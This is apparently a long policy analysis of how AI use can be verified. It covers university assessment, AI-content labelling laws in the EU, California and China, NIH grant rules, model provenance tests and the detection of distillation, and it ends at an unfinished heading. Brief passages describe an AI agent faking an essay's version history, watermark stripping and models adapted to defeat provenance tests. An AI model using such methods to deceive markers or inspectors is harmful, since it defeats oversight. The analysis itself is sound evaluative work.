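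The main report, the Office for Students' *Making AI work for students* (2026), concludes that students can often use AI to complete unsupervised work to a high standard without having the knowledge the work is meant to test. Detection tools do not reliably identify such work, and universities usually can't establish conclusively whether a student followed their AI policy. Students are also often unsure what the policy allows. The report says secure assessments, designed to prevent AI use, will "often be the most effective". It is more cautious about tasks that build in AI, which it says will often be good for students but need careful design to remain a valid test.

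These conclusions are the judgement of people who agreed to take part, not the result of a test. *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024) describes an earlier experiment at the University of Reading. Peter Scarfe and three colleagues submitted answers from OpenAI's GPT-4 to unsupervised online exams in five psychology modules, under the names of 33 invented students. The markers, who did not know, raised no concern about 94% of the submissions and gave them marks about half a degree class higher on average than those of real students. The experiment covered only one department, but models have improved a lot since then.

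Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026) reported that the Office for Students (OfS), England's higher education regulator, was urging universities to consider a return to in-person and closed-book exams. Rust's *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater* (2026) replied that protecting the integrity of assessment does not mean scrapping coursework, though the OfS had not asked universities to scrap it. *Making AI work for students* (2026), by Fleming and Harrison-Graves, who work for the OfS and Advance HE, lists presentations, performances and practical assessments alongside exams, and says that heavy-handed intervention could hold back innovation.

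McVitty agrees with the conclusions but finds them fairly obvious. Most university leaders already know that essays are vulnerable but lack money, a roadmap and colleagues who agree with them. McVitty would have preferred advice on how to make the changes over another account of what needs changing. HEPI's *The perfect storm* (2026) found that British universities had no single response to AI.

### Sydney's two lanes

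The University of Sydney developed the best-known plan for a whole institution, which divides assessment into two lanes. Lane 1 tasks are supervised, and the teacher controls which AI tools students may use, if any. Lane 2 tasks are open, and students may use AI. The plan is close to the AI Assessment Scale without its two unenforceable levels, AI planning and AI collaboration.

Australia's higher education regulator has adopted the model, according to Northeastern University's *Assessment in an AI-Ubiquitous World*. The University of Bath has a version of it, and Davis's memo cancelling Turnitin's detector at Washington State University also referred instructors to Sydney's lanes.

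Ansari points out that a secure task shows what a student can do unaided, while an open task shows the quality of the work a student can produce with the available tools. Sydney therefore audits whole degree programmes and assigns every assessment to the secure or open lane, instead of leaving each course to decide alone. A degree can then include plenty of open work as long as students demonstrate the essential skills under supervision somewhere. This requires a lot of negotiation, because a department has to agree on which skills are essential and who will give up an essay to make room for an exam.

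A department that relabelled its old essays as open and changed nothing else would be making another discursive change. Students who used a chatbot would no longer be breaking a rule, but the chatbot could still do the whole task, so the mark would be weak evidence of what the student can do.

In *The two-lane road to hell is paved with good intentions*, Curtis (2025) argues that the two-lane approach is well meant but would impoverish education because it is all or nothing. Some tasks fit neither lane. For example, a history teacher may want students to spend two weeks building an argument by themselves and then use a chatbot to correct their grammar. Under two lanes, the teacher must either supervise the two weeks of work or let students use the chatbot for the argument as well. The teacher can still advise students to leave the chatbot until the end, and some will listen, but those who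 ignore the advice may get better marks.

### Invigilated and handwritten exams

An invigilated exam takes less staff time than the other kinds of supervision, and if students write by hand, staff don't have to monitor computer use. With one invigilator for every 30 students, a three-hour exam for 200 students needs seven invigilators, or 21 hours of staff time, not counting marking.

A closed-book exam is good at testing what students remember and how well they can reason quickly, but it can't test whether they can find sources, change their minds and rewrite over three weeks. A department that replaces every essay with an exam therefore gets more reliable marks for a narrower set of skills.

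Students whose disability slows their handwriting may need extra time and a computer, which staff have to lock down. Students with caring duties can't choose to work in the evening or at the weekend, because an exam has a fixed time and place. Fleming and Harrison-Graves insist that secure assessment must also be accessible and inclusive, but the OfS report's summary gives no figures for how exams affect either group. John Richardson's 2015 review, *Coursework versus examinations in end-of-module assessment*, found that students tend to get lower marks in exams than in coursework, and that the gap is similar for men and women and across ethnic groups.

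Students also cheat in supervised exams. In *Detecting contract cheating* (2021), Rowena Harper, Tracey Bretag and Kiata Rundle analysed a survey of more than 14,000 students at eight Australian universities. Help from other people, such as someone passing on answers, was more common in exams than in written assignments, and staff noticed it less often. The survey was done when most university exams took place in halls, before the pandemic and ChatGPT. Northeastern University reports a more recent worry that even in-person assessment is getting harder to secure. A student who secretly uses a phone in the toilet during an exam can now get far better answers than in 2019.

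The problem is much larger without supervision, though. *How common is cheating in online exams and did it increase during the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Philip Newton and Keioni Essex, 2024) combined studies covering 4,672 students, of whom 44.7% admitted to cheating in online exams. The most common reason they gave was that they had the opportunity. Remote monitoring seemed to reduce cheating, but there was little data on it.

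### Oral defences

An oral defence tests whether students understand the work they handed in. Newcastle University suggests short defences, quick walk-throughs of a student's code and interviews in which students explain their method. A student who can explain and defend every step has shown the understanding that matters in many courses, whether or not AI wrote the first draft. The method is weaker for assessing writing, because a student can study an AI-written essay until they can easily answer questions about it.

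The main drawback of oral defences is the time they take. A 20-minute conversation with each of 200 students takes one examiner 67 hours, more than three times as long as invigilating an exam for the same class. A university could save most of that time by questioning a random tenth of the class, but spot checks deter less. Suppose questioning exposes 80% of students who didn't do the work and wrongly catches 2% of those who did. If a chatbot saves a student ten hours, questioning everyone makes cheating not worthwhile once the penalty is worse than 13 hours of lost work. With spot checks, the penalty has to be worse than 128 hours. Universities that use spot checks to save staff time therefore need harsher punishments, which require the sort of proof that oral defences were supposed to make unnecessary.

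Software may change this. In late 2025 Panos Ipeirotis, who teaches at New York University's business school, had an AI voice program examine 36 students for about 25 minutes each, which cost about $15 in total. Most found it more stressful than a written exam.

Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, objects that oral exams favour people who think fast and talk easily over those who think slowly and write well. The limited experimental evidence gives this objection little support. For *Oral versus written assessments* (2012), Huxham, Campbell and Westwood randomly assigned 99 biology students at a Scottish university to answer the same questions either orally or in writing. The oral group tended to be more nervous but got clearly better marks, and no particular group of students seemed to be at a disadvantage. A sample of that size would easily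 miss harm to a handful of students who stammer or are autistic. Those students need an alternative, and the ombudsman's cases suggest that universities don't always think of one in advance.

### Drafts and version histories

Goldbach would rather assess the drafting process. A student who works on an essay for six weeks leaves behind confused early drafts and an argument that fell apart and was rebuilt, and Goldbach thinks students learn by going through these stages. Teachers who mark this work are also assessing something useful, which isn't true when they rely on a detector score. Goldbach founded a company that sells software for documenting the writing process, so Goldbach has an interest in promoting this approach.

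Goldbach also claims that a paraphrasing tool can't fake such a record, because it produces only a finished text. That is true, but a student can still fake a version history by reading a chatbot's essay off a phone and typing it in. AI agents make this easier. An agent that can operate a word processor can write an outline on Monday, add three clumsy paragraphs on Wednesday and revise them over the weekend. Bassett and colleagues raised this objection to using drafts as evidence, and a teacher who looks only at the file can't answer it.

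Ansari separates measures that add temporary friction from those that provide assurance, and version histories increasingly belong with the first kind. They deter students from pasting in a chatbot's answer only until somebody sells a convenient way to fake them. A supervised session provides assurance because it doesn't depend on the limits of current software. Twenty-one of the 55 documents in Ansari's sample mention checking students' work by questioning them or by looking at their process. These two checks are worth combining, since a student who developed an argument over six weeks should be able to explain what was wrong with an earlier version.

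Drafts still help honest students. An earlier bibliography helped clear the thesis student at Groningen of fraud. But drafts become a weaker defence as they get easier to fake, and a panel that learns to distrust version histories will distrust genuine ones too.

### Declarations of AI use

A declaration costs the university almost nothing and includes only what the student chooses to disclose. The opinion piece that Ansari set out to test argues that asking students whether they used AI, and how much, yields little of value and encourages a culture of confession. Ansari's findings were more mixed, since universities value declarations but many students seem not to complete them. McVitty describes students who are anxious about declaring their own AI use while suspecting that their classmates gain from hiding theirs.

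The AI declaration in Ansari's paper is an example of a full one. It states that AI tools helped draft the research questions, one of the four propositions, the structure of the decision procedure and several future scenarios, and that a language model extracted data from every source. This tells readers a good deal about where to be careful, but outsiders could not have worked it out from the text, and nobody can confirm that the list is complete.

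Declarations make the most sense in Lane 2, where students are allowed to use AI and have less to fear from admitting it. A teacher can then ask how a student used a chatbot in order to teach the student to use it better.

### Does dropping detection leave open work unprotected?

Jisc describes a decisive shift away from automated detection, and notes that for many assignments this leaves only human markers to spot AI use unless universities redesign the task. The body that sets common rules for British school and college exams still allows detector results as one part of the evidence. The critics have a point about universities that have dropped detectors without changing their essays. A student there can get credit for a chatbot's work, and employers may eventually notice. Goldbach warns that honest students will lose most if employers stop trusting degrees. The House of Lords Library's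 *Is AI weakening the value of a university degree?* (2026) briefed members on the question.

Carrigan, in *We need structural changes to assessment rather than discursive changes*, worries that redesigning every assessment will take years at universities with little money, and that trust in their qualifications could collapse before they finish. This risk is the best argument for keeping a detector in the meantime.

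The Oxford e-Research Centre replies that detectors catch only the students who use AI badly, and give teachers a false sense of security about the rest. The tests on humanized text mostly support this. Catching careless students still has some value, but where the rules allow polishing, a university that relied on flags to protect its degrees could harm students who earned them.

Newcastle University's approach answers the critics better. It may accept open tasks that are at high risk from AI but important for learning, as long as students show the key skills in more secure assessments at the same stage of the degree. How well this works depends on how the marks are weighted. In England, an average of 60 usually earns an upper second-class degree and an average of 50 a lower second. A student might score 45 under supervision and 72 on open work that a chatbot mostly wrote. If open work makes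 up 60% of the marks, the student averages 61 and gets an upper second. If it makes up 20%, the student averages 50 and just gets a lower second. A university could also require a pass in every supervised assessment, but this student would pass them all, since the pass mark is usually 40. The requirement would stop students from passing on open work alone, but it wouldn't stop that work from raising their degree class, which many employers look at.

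Dissertations are harder to fit into this scheme. They carry a lot of marks and are supposed to certify that students can do sustained independent research, so a university can't move them into an exam hall or reduce their weight to almost nothing without defeating their purpose. An hour of questioning can show whether students understand their dissertations, but it is a weaker test of whether they could have come up with the argument themselves.

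## Do laws on labelling AI content face the same problem?

A university that wants to know whether a student used a chatbot has to judge from the finished essay. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and China have mostly avoided this problem by requiring the companies that make AI tools to mark what those tools produce. The marks are meant to let anyone who comes across an image, a recording or, in some places, a text check whether AI made it.

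An official can use a company's AI tool to check whether it marks its output. But the mark is only useful if it stays attached as content moves between websites, and if people who want to deceive others also use tools that add it. Otherwise, people have to guess from the content itself whether AI made it.

### What the three laws require

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has separate rules for providers and deployers. Providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market, must add a mark that software can read to the audio, images, video and text their systems generate. Deployers, the people or organisations that use AI professionally, must visibly label deepfakes and some AI-written text that they publish to inform the public. In its guidelines on the article, the European Commission (2026) adds that providers must also make sure that people who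 see the content have some means of reading the mark.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, with one exception. Under a late amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), providers had until 2 December to add marks to systems that were already on the market. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended article, which gives this date.

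Much of the technical detail is in a voluntary code of practice that six independent experts drafted. Companies that sign it get a simpler way to show they comply with the law, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The code's two main methods, according to the law firm PLMJ, are an invisible watermark in the content itself and digitally signed metadata, which is information stored in a file alongside the content. The signature makes tampering evident. Companies can also keep logs of what their systems produced, or store a compact "fingerprint" of each output to compare with a suspicious file later.

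California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) moved its start date from January 2026 to 2 August. Another bill, SB 1000, changed parts of the act again and took effect on 30 September, according to CalMatters (2026). Any company whose generator is open to the public in California must now include a hidden disclosure in each output, where technically feasible. The disclosure gives the company's name, the system and its version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content.

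China's rules, the oldest of the three, have applied since 1 September 2025. Under the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AI services must add labels that people can notice and hidden identifiers in the file's metadata. According to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025), app stores must check an app's labelling materials before listing it, and people who publish AI content must declare it.

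| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who adds the mark | Makers of AI systems | Makers of AI systems | AI services |
| Content | Text, images, audio, video | Images, audio, video | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes |
| Kind of mark | Machine-readable | Hidden | Visible and hidden |
| How people read it | Maker's tool or a shared one | Free tool from the maker or a third party | Visible label, or a notice from the platform |
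| Platforms | Encouraged to keep marks | Must look for marks and show them from January 2027 | Must check for labels and show them |
| Users | Professionals must label deepfakes and some text | No duty under this act | Must declare AI content they publish |
| Who enforces it | National authorities and the EU's AI Office | Attorney General, city attorneys, county counsel | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies |

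The academics who led the work on the EU code's marking rules say the rules align with California's, according to *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (Office of Senator Josh Becker, 2026). A company may therefore be able to satisfy both with much the same mark on its images.

### Testing the company instead of the content

To check whether a company marks its AI images, an inspector can open an ordinary account, generate 100 images and run each one through the company's own detection tool. The inspector knows that AI made all 100, so there is no base rate to estimate and no risk of accusing an innocent author. If the company left the mark off one image in 20, the chance that all 100 would carry it is only 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰). The inspector can also crop, compress and screenshot the images and count how many marks survive. That would test the EU's requirement that marks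 be robust, which the European Commission takes to include withstanding common alterations and deliberate attacks.

A well-known company that breaks such a rule is very likely to get caught, and one that obeys is very unlikely to be punished by mistake, so under the deterrence formula a fairly small penalty should be enough. The EU's maximum fine is large, at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026). For a company with sales of €10 billion, 3% is €300 million. California charges $5,000 per violation and counts each day as a separate violation. If a court counted one violation a day, a company that ignored the law for a year would owe about $1.8 million, which a large AI company might prefer to pay rather than comply.

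Many companies added no mark when they had no duty to. In a 2025 study of watermarking under the AI Act, Bram Rijsbosch, Gijs van Dijck and Konrad Kollnig tested 50 widely used image generators. Only 38% had adequate machine-readable marking, and only 18% had adequate visible labelling of deepfakes. They ran the test before the duties in any of the three laws took effect, so repeating it now would give a fairly direct measure of how much difference the laws have made.

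Early reports from China suggest that large companies respond quickly. The summary of Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025), which is labelled "AI generated", lists DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and the video app Douyin among the firms that had introduced measures by the third day. Zhipu's chatbot displayed a notice and added a disclaimer to text that users copied. The list doesn't show how often the labels appear or what smaller companies did.

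Yu Yonghe, who heads a technology bureau at the Cyberspace Administration of China, argued in February 2026 that labelling had turned old questions about who generated what into workable rules (Geopolitechs, *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, 2026). Yu's agency wrote the rules, so an outside test of Chinese apps would be better evidence of whether the rules work.

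### Marks that get lost

Even if a company marks everything it makes, people may see most of it without a mark. Common screenshot tools, file compression and image editors can remove a watermark fairly easily, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026). The coalition behind C2PA, the leading metadata standard, acknowledges that metadata is easy to remove too. Its partial remedy, described in TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, is to pair metadata with a watermark or fingerprint. If someone strips the metadata, a tool can use the other marker to find a copy stored elsewhere.

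Social media platforms often fail to label AI content. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign of where it came from. The same year, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, put 516 AI-made posts on large platforms, which correctly labelled only about 30% of them.

A platform that only distributes other people's content has no duty under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, though the Commission "strongly" encourages it to keep the marks. Companies that sign the code promise to leave existing metadata in place when their own AI systems transform a file, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry. They also promise to forbid their users from removing it. This ban is about as hard to enforce as a ban on using chatbots at home, because an image with its mark removed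 looks the same as one that never had a mark.

From 1 January 2027, California will go further by requiring platforms with more than two million monthly users to look for provenance data in widely used formats, show it to users and not knowingly strip it where that is technically feasible. An inspector can test this as Indicator did, by uploading marked files and checking what the platform displays. The duty on platforms is therefore nearly as easy to check as the duty on AI companies, at least for standard formats.

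Chinese platforms already have to label AI content, and the wording depends on the evidence. If a file's metadata identify it as AI-made, the platform tells viewers so. If they don't but the uploader declares AI use, the notice says that AI may have generated the content. If there is neither, the platform must still add a "suspected" notice when it detects other traces of AI. These "suspected" notices depend on the kind of detection that many universities have abandoned. But a mistaken notice on a video does much less harm than a misconduct hearing, so platforms can tolerate a higher error rate.

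### What a missing mark means

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 images on a platform come from AI and that 60% of those still have a readable mark. Then 180 images would be marked, and 120 of the 820 unmarked images, or about 15%, would be AI-made. An unmarked image would be about half as likely to be AI-made as an image picked at random, so a missing mark is useful evidence that an image is real, but far from proof. If viewers assume that everything unmarked is genuine, those 120 images become more convincing than they would have been without the law.

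Senator Josh Becker, who wrote California's act, gave this danger as one reason for SB 1000. The original act required companies to offer users the option of a visible label. Becker argued that visible labels imply, rightly or wrongly, that unlabelled content is authentic and labelled content is suspect. He also argued that some marks could not yet survive compression or deliberate attacks. Legislators deleted the requirement. TechNet, an industry group, had called visible labels unfeasible, while the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected that they are the easiest way for consumers to learn where content comes from.

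Lawmakers weakened this labelling rule partly because marks are unreliable, but the change is small, since anyone who wanted to deceive people would have declined the visible label anyway. The same bill strengthened the act in other ways, chiefly by extending it to generators with fewer than a million monthly users.

SB 1000 also renamed the tool that companies must provide, from "AI detection tool" to "disclosure verification tool". The new name is more accurate, since the tool only has to recognise the company's own output. Someone who doubts an image may need to try several companies' tools, and could still miss the generator that made it. The European Commission wants providers to use shared, publicly available tools, but accepts separate ones until standards for watermarks exist.

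Watermarks can also make genuine content look fake. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warns that someone can run a genuine video through a generator that changes nothing except to add a watermark, then cite the watermark as evidence that the video is fake. Under SB 1000, the hidden disclosure should describe such a video as altered rather than created by AI, but this helps only viewers who check the details.

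Meta had already run into a similar problem without anyone trying to deceive. In 2024 it began putting a "Made with AI" label on Facebook and Instagram posts when the files' metadata pointed to AI tools, and photographers complained that minor retouching triggered it. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" in July, and in September it moved the label into a menu for content that AI had only edited. As with polished essays, the mark correctly recorded the use of an AI tool, but viewers thought AI had made the whole picture. California's legislators avoided some of these misunderstandings by exempting minor changes such as cropping, sharpening and colour correction.

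### Generators that add no mark

People who intend harm can choose a tool that doesn't mark its output. The committee's analysis describes apps built on open-source models that turn photographs of clothed women and girls into fake nudes. Sites of this kind had more than 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. Requiring well-known companies to mark their output does little about them, and in July 2026 the EU chose to prohibit such systems outright.

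In the EU, free and open-source AI systems must mark their output like any other system. But developers who release only a model, or another component that is not a complete system, have no duty under Article 50, though the Commission encourages them to build marking in. Someone who downloads such a model can run it on their own computer without marking its output, which leaves inspectors with no account to examine and no company to fine.

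California will try to reach these models through the websites that host them. From January 2027, sites may not knowingly offer downloads of generators that don't add the required disclosures. A company that licenses its model to others and knows a licensee has disabled the marking must end the licence or send the licensee a notice within 72 hours. A licensee that gets a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it and report back. If it doesn't, the company must tell the Attorney General.

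Both rules depend on what the site or company knows. SB 1000 explicitly frees companies from any duty to monitor or investigate their licensees, so a company that never checks on them has nothing to report. TechNet still complained that the bill makes developers police their customers. Requiring companies to monitor every licensee would close the gap, but they would then have to inspect what other businesses do with their software.

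### Text, and what the EU law means for essays

Text is harder to mark than an image because people copy it without the file. When someone pastes a chatbot's paragraph into an essay, the metadata is lost, and a visible disclaimer like Zhipu's is easy to delete. A watermark in the choice of words survives copying but weakens when another model paraphrases the text. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that standards for images and video have progressed, while it is "far less clear" how to watermark text.

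The EU included text despite these difficulties. Under a draft of the code, companies could use fingerprints or logs where neither metadata nor a watermark was reliable, according to Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. A company with a log can compare a doubtful passage with what its model wrote. This can work well for text copied exactly, but heavy rewriting makes a match harder to find, and each company can search only its own records. Logging what people generate also raises privacy concerns, and the Commission says marking and detection must comply with data protection law.

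The European Commission exempts computer code, very short outputs, grammar correction, minor stylistic polishing and translation from marking. Summaries must be marked, and so must rewrites that change style, structure and meaning. This is close to the limit that many universities set for AI polishing, but the AI company is in a better position to apply it. When a student pastes in a draft, the company's system could compare it with the model's version, while a lecturer usually sees only the final essay. If companies did this well, a watermark would suggest that the model had contributed more than a light edit. But they may find it simpler to mark everything, and then the watermark would again fail to separate polished essays from generated ones.

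Article 50 does not require students to disclose AI use, since the Commission treats writing homework with AI as personal use. But the company behind the chatbot must still mark the text and give people who come across it a means of detection. In principle, a lecturer in the EU could therefore check an essay with the company's tool. A match would be much stronger evidence than a detector's flag, though a missing mark would prove little. However, the company only has to do what is technically feasible, and need not use a method that is not yet on the market.

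### Rules that depend on users

The EU's labelling rules for users exempt many of the people who would be hardest to check. Someone who makes a deepfake and posts it on social media in a personal capacity does not have to label it, though other laws may apply. The rules mainly cover professionals, such as broadcasters, advertisers and news publishers, who have staff and records that officials can examine.

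Publishers are also exempt from labelling AI text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility, but readers can't tell from an article whether anyone reviewed it. Voluntary disclosure seems rare. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues checked 100 American newspaper articles that Pangram had flagged as AI-written and found that only five disclosed AI use. No law required most of these newspapers to disclose it, and a few flags may have been wrong, but the result suggests that rules relying on writers to report their own AI use may work poorly.

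China allows companies to pass some of the labelling to users. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content*, a provider may in some cases supply content without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The hidden identifier remains in the file, so a platform can still catch a user who doesn't declare the content, unless the user has also removed the identifier.

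The United States National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, has a rule much closer to a university's. Since 25 September 2025, it has refused to consider grant applications if AI substantially developed them or any of their sections, according to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025). Researchers may use AI for limited help. The rule makes the applicant responsible, and NIH cannot watch an application being written or ask a chatbot company to mark only the forbidden parts.

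NIH relies on researchers' promises, AI detection and the threat of penalties. At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), the lead researcher must certify that the application is original and not substantially developed by AI, according to UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*. NIH uses AI-detection technology, according to *NIH to reject research applications written by AI* in Becker's Hospital Review. If NIH detects AI after awarding a grant, it may refer the case to the federal Office of Research Integrity as possible misconduct. It may also disallow costs, withhold future awards, and suspend or end the grant.

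The word "substantially" sets the limit where detectors are least reliable. In the 2026 tests, Pangram flagged polished research abstracts far more often than polished peer reviews, and a grant application is probably closer in style to an abstract. An investigator who let a model tidy up a proposal could therefore be flagged without breaking the rule. A flag alone would be a weak reason to stop research already under way. NIH would have a stronger case if the application also contained invented citations, which its notice lists among the risks of using AI.

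The same policy also limits each lead researcher to six applications a year, which NIH can enforce by counting applications, without detecting whether AI wrote them. *NIH Just Capped Grant Applications at Six Per Year* (Almeida, 2026), a post on a software company's blog, links the limit to one researcher who submitted more than 40 in a single round, a number it attributes to NIH's own notice. Someone who used to send 40 now gains much less from producing them with a chatbot. But the cap also restricts researchers who write every word themselves, including those who would have had a good seventh idea.

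## What does this imply for rules on powerful AI models?

Some proposed rules on powerful AI models, like NIH's cap on applications, depend on counting things, mainly the chips used to train the models. Others depend on someone recognising where a model came from or what its developer trained it on, which is more like a lecturer trying to tell whether a student used AI to write an essay.

The people who propose these rules take their comparisons from outside education. Two committee chairs in the US House of Representatives compare Chinese AI models to Huawei's network equipment, and Mauricio Baker's 2023 report *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* draws on the Cold War. The comparison with essays is an inference from what happened in schools and universities, and it fits some of the rules much better than others.

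### Chinese models in federal contracts

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and run it. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. In June 2025, members of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) introduced a bill to stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Republican chairs of the Select Committee and the Homeland Security Committee also recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. As examples of companies that use such models, the chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which developed the coding tool Cursor.

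An agency can check its own computers, but a contractor's software may contain a model that came through several suppliers. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), American companies already use Chinese models widely, and much of that use is hard to track. Someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where the model came from. The chairs contrast this with Huawei's equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove. The removal was slow and expensive, but radios on cell towers are easier to find than models inside software.

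The government is better placed than a university to catch lies about AI use. Often only the student knows how an essay was written, but at a company, the engineers who chose a model know which one it is, and there may be download records and emails about it. The False Claims Act makes contractors who knowingly submit false claims for payment liable for three times the government's loss, and it gives a share of the money to insiders who sue on the government's behalf. A contractor that lies about a model therefore risks being sued by its own staff.

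The chairs also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in an AI product. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) notes that the federal cybersecurity agency CISA called in 2023 for such lists to cover AI models and their data. The paper argues that much foundational work is needed before the lists can be widely used, according to CyberScoop. A bill of materials is a declaration, like the ones universities ask of students, and a contractor who trusts a supplier's inaccurate list may sign a false one in good faith.

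### Testing a model's ancestry

If the paperwork is missing or doubtful, an official could try to work out a model's origin from its behaviour. Developers usually adapt an existing model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new examples. The adapted model tends to keep answering much as the original did. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) uses this similarity to test whether one model derives from another, without access to either model's parameters.

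The tester sends the same prompts to the suspect model, the possible parent and a set of unrelated models, and counts how often the suspect gives the same next word as each of the others. Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 60% of 3,000 prompts, and with the most similar unrelated model on 45%. A gap that large is very unlikely to arise by chance, so the tester concludes that the suspect derives from the parent. Like the later AI-text detectors, the method uses a comparison instead of a fixed cut-off.

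In a trial on more than 600 models, the test found 80% to 90% of the derived models, and 90% to 95% of the models it identified as derived really were. These are good results, but the models in the trial had at most 4 billion parameters, and the largest Chinese models have hundreds of times as many. A positive result would also be less reliable among contractors who mostly obeyed a ban, for the same reason that flags are less reliable in a class where most students are honest.

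Checking more possible parents leads to more errors. An official who doesn't know which Chinese model to look for has to try them all. With 50 candidates and an independent 1% chance of a false match for each, a model with no Chinese ancestor would match at least one about 40% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The official can demand stronger evidence for each match, but will then miss more models that do have a Chinese parent.

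*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) controls false matches much more tightly. Developers shuffle their training examples into a random order, and a model memorizes the examples it saw late in training slightly better than the early ones. The tester measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each example and checks whether it tends to be higher for later examples. Because the order was random, a model unconnected to that training run could show this pattern only by luck. In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned models, the probability of getting a pattern that strong by luck was about one in 100 million or less in all but six cases.

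ICML's hidden phrases protected honest reviewers in the same way, through a random choice unrelated to how they wrote. But normally only the original developer knows the order of the training examples. The test is therefore very useful to a company trying to prove that someone copied its model, and much less useful to an American official looking for a Chinese model, who would need records from the Chinese developer.

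*Stemma* (2026) suits the official better. The tester needs full access to the possible parent, which anyone can get if its parameters are public, but only written answers from the suspect. The method also allows for differences in how companies set up the same model. But it assumes nobody has adapted the suspect model to defeat the test, which is reasonable for a contractor who doesn't know what a supplier delivered but not for one with something to hide. Such a test would catch careless and ignorant contractors more easily than dishonest ones, much as AI-text detectors mostly catch students who paste in a chatbot's answer unchanged.

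Even a perfect test would not settle which models a rule covers. An American company might download a Chinese model and spend months training it on its own data. The test would correctly detect that the new model came from a Chinese one, just as Pangram correctly detects AI wording in an essay that a student wrote and a model polished. The government would still have to decide whether the new model counts as Chinese, and how much further training it would take to change that.

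Losing a federal contract over a false match could ruin a small company. But a company that trained its own model can usually clear itself by showing an inspector its training records or letting the inspector compare the two models' parameters. An honest student accused of using AI has no evidence that strong. A company that bought its model would be in a weaker position and might have to ask its supplier for the proof.

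### Catching distillation at the source

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict competitors from distilling their models, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China.

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the six companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) notes that this is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them.

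The company that runs the stronger model can look for distillation in its own records while it happens, or someone can examine the finished copy afterwards. Checking the records is far easier because the company knows exactly what its model produced and for which account.

The agencies advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, subscriptions used far more heavily than is normal for their price, and traffic on the scale of a large business. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* reports that OpenAI uses machine learning and human reviewers to find users who score the model's answers, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data.

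A single request is rarely enough to prove misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking for careful data analysis, which any business might send. The prompt becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

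The Alibaba case shows why coordination matters more than any one account's behaviour. Anthropic accused the company of extracting Claude's capabilities through more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026, using almost 25,000 accounts (Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic later counted over 151 million exchanges from May to July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or as many as 850 each.

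Chakraborty and colleagues' argument about collections of text applies well here, because a company selling access to a model has millions of samples, while a lecturer has a handful of essays.

After finding a coordinated group of accounts, a company still has to work out who controls it. Anthropic says it linked the accounts to particular companies through internet addresses, details attached to the requests, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. Some of those details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's traffic matched its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of that traffic moved to the new model within 24 hours. These clues don't depend on the wording of the prompts, so they add much more evidence than running a second detector on a flagged essay does. But they are in the private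 records of companies that compete with the accused, so outsiders mostly have to take Anthropic's and OpenAI's word for them.

### What the accused companies and China replied

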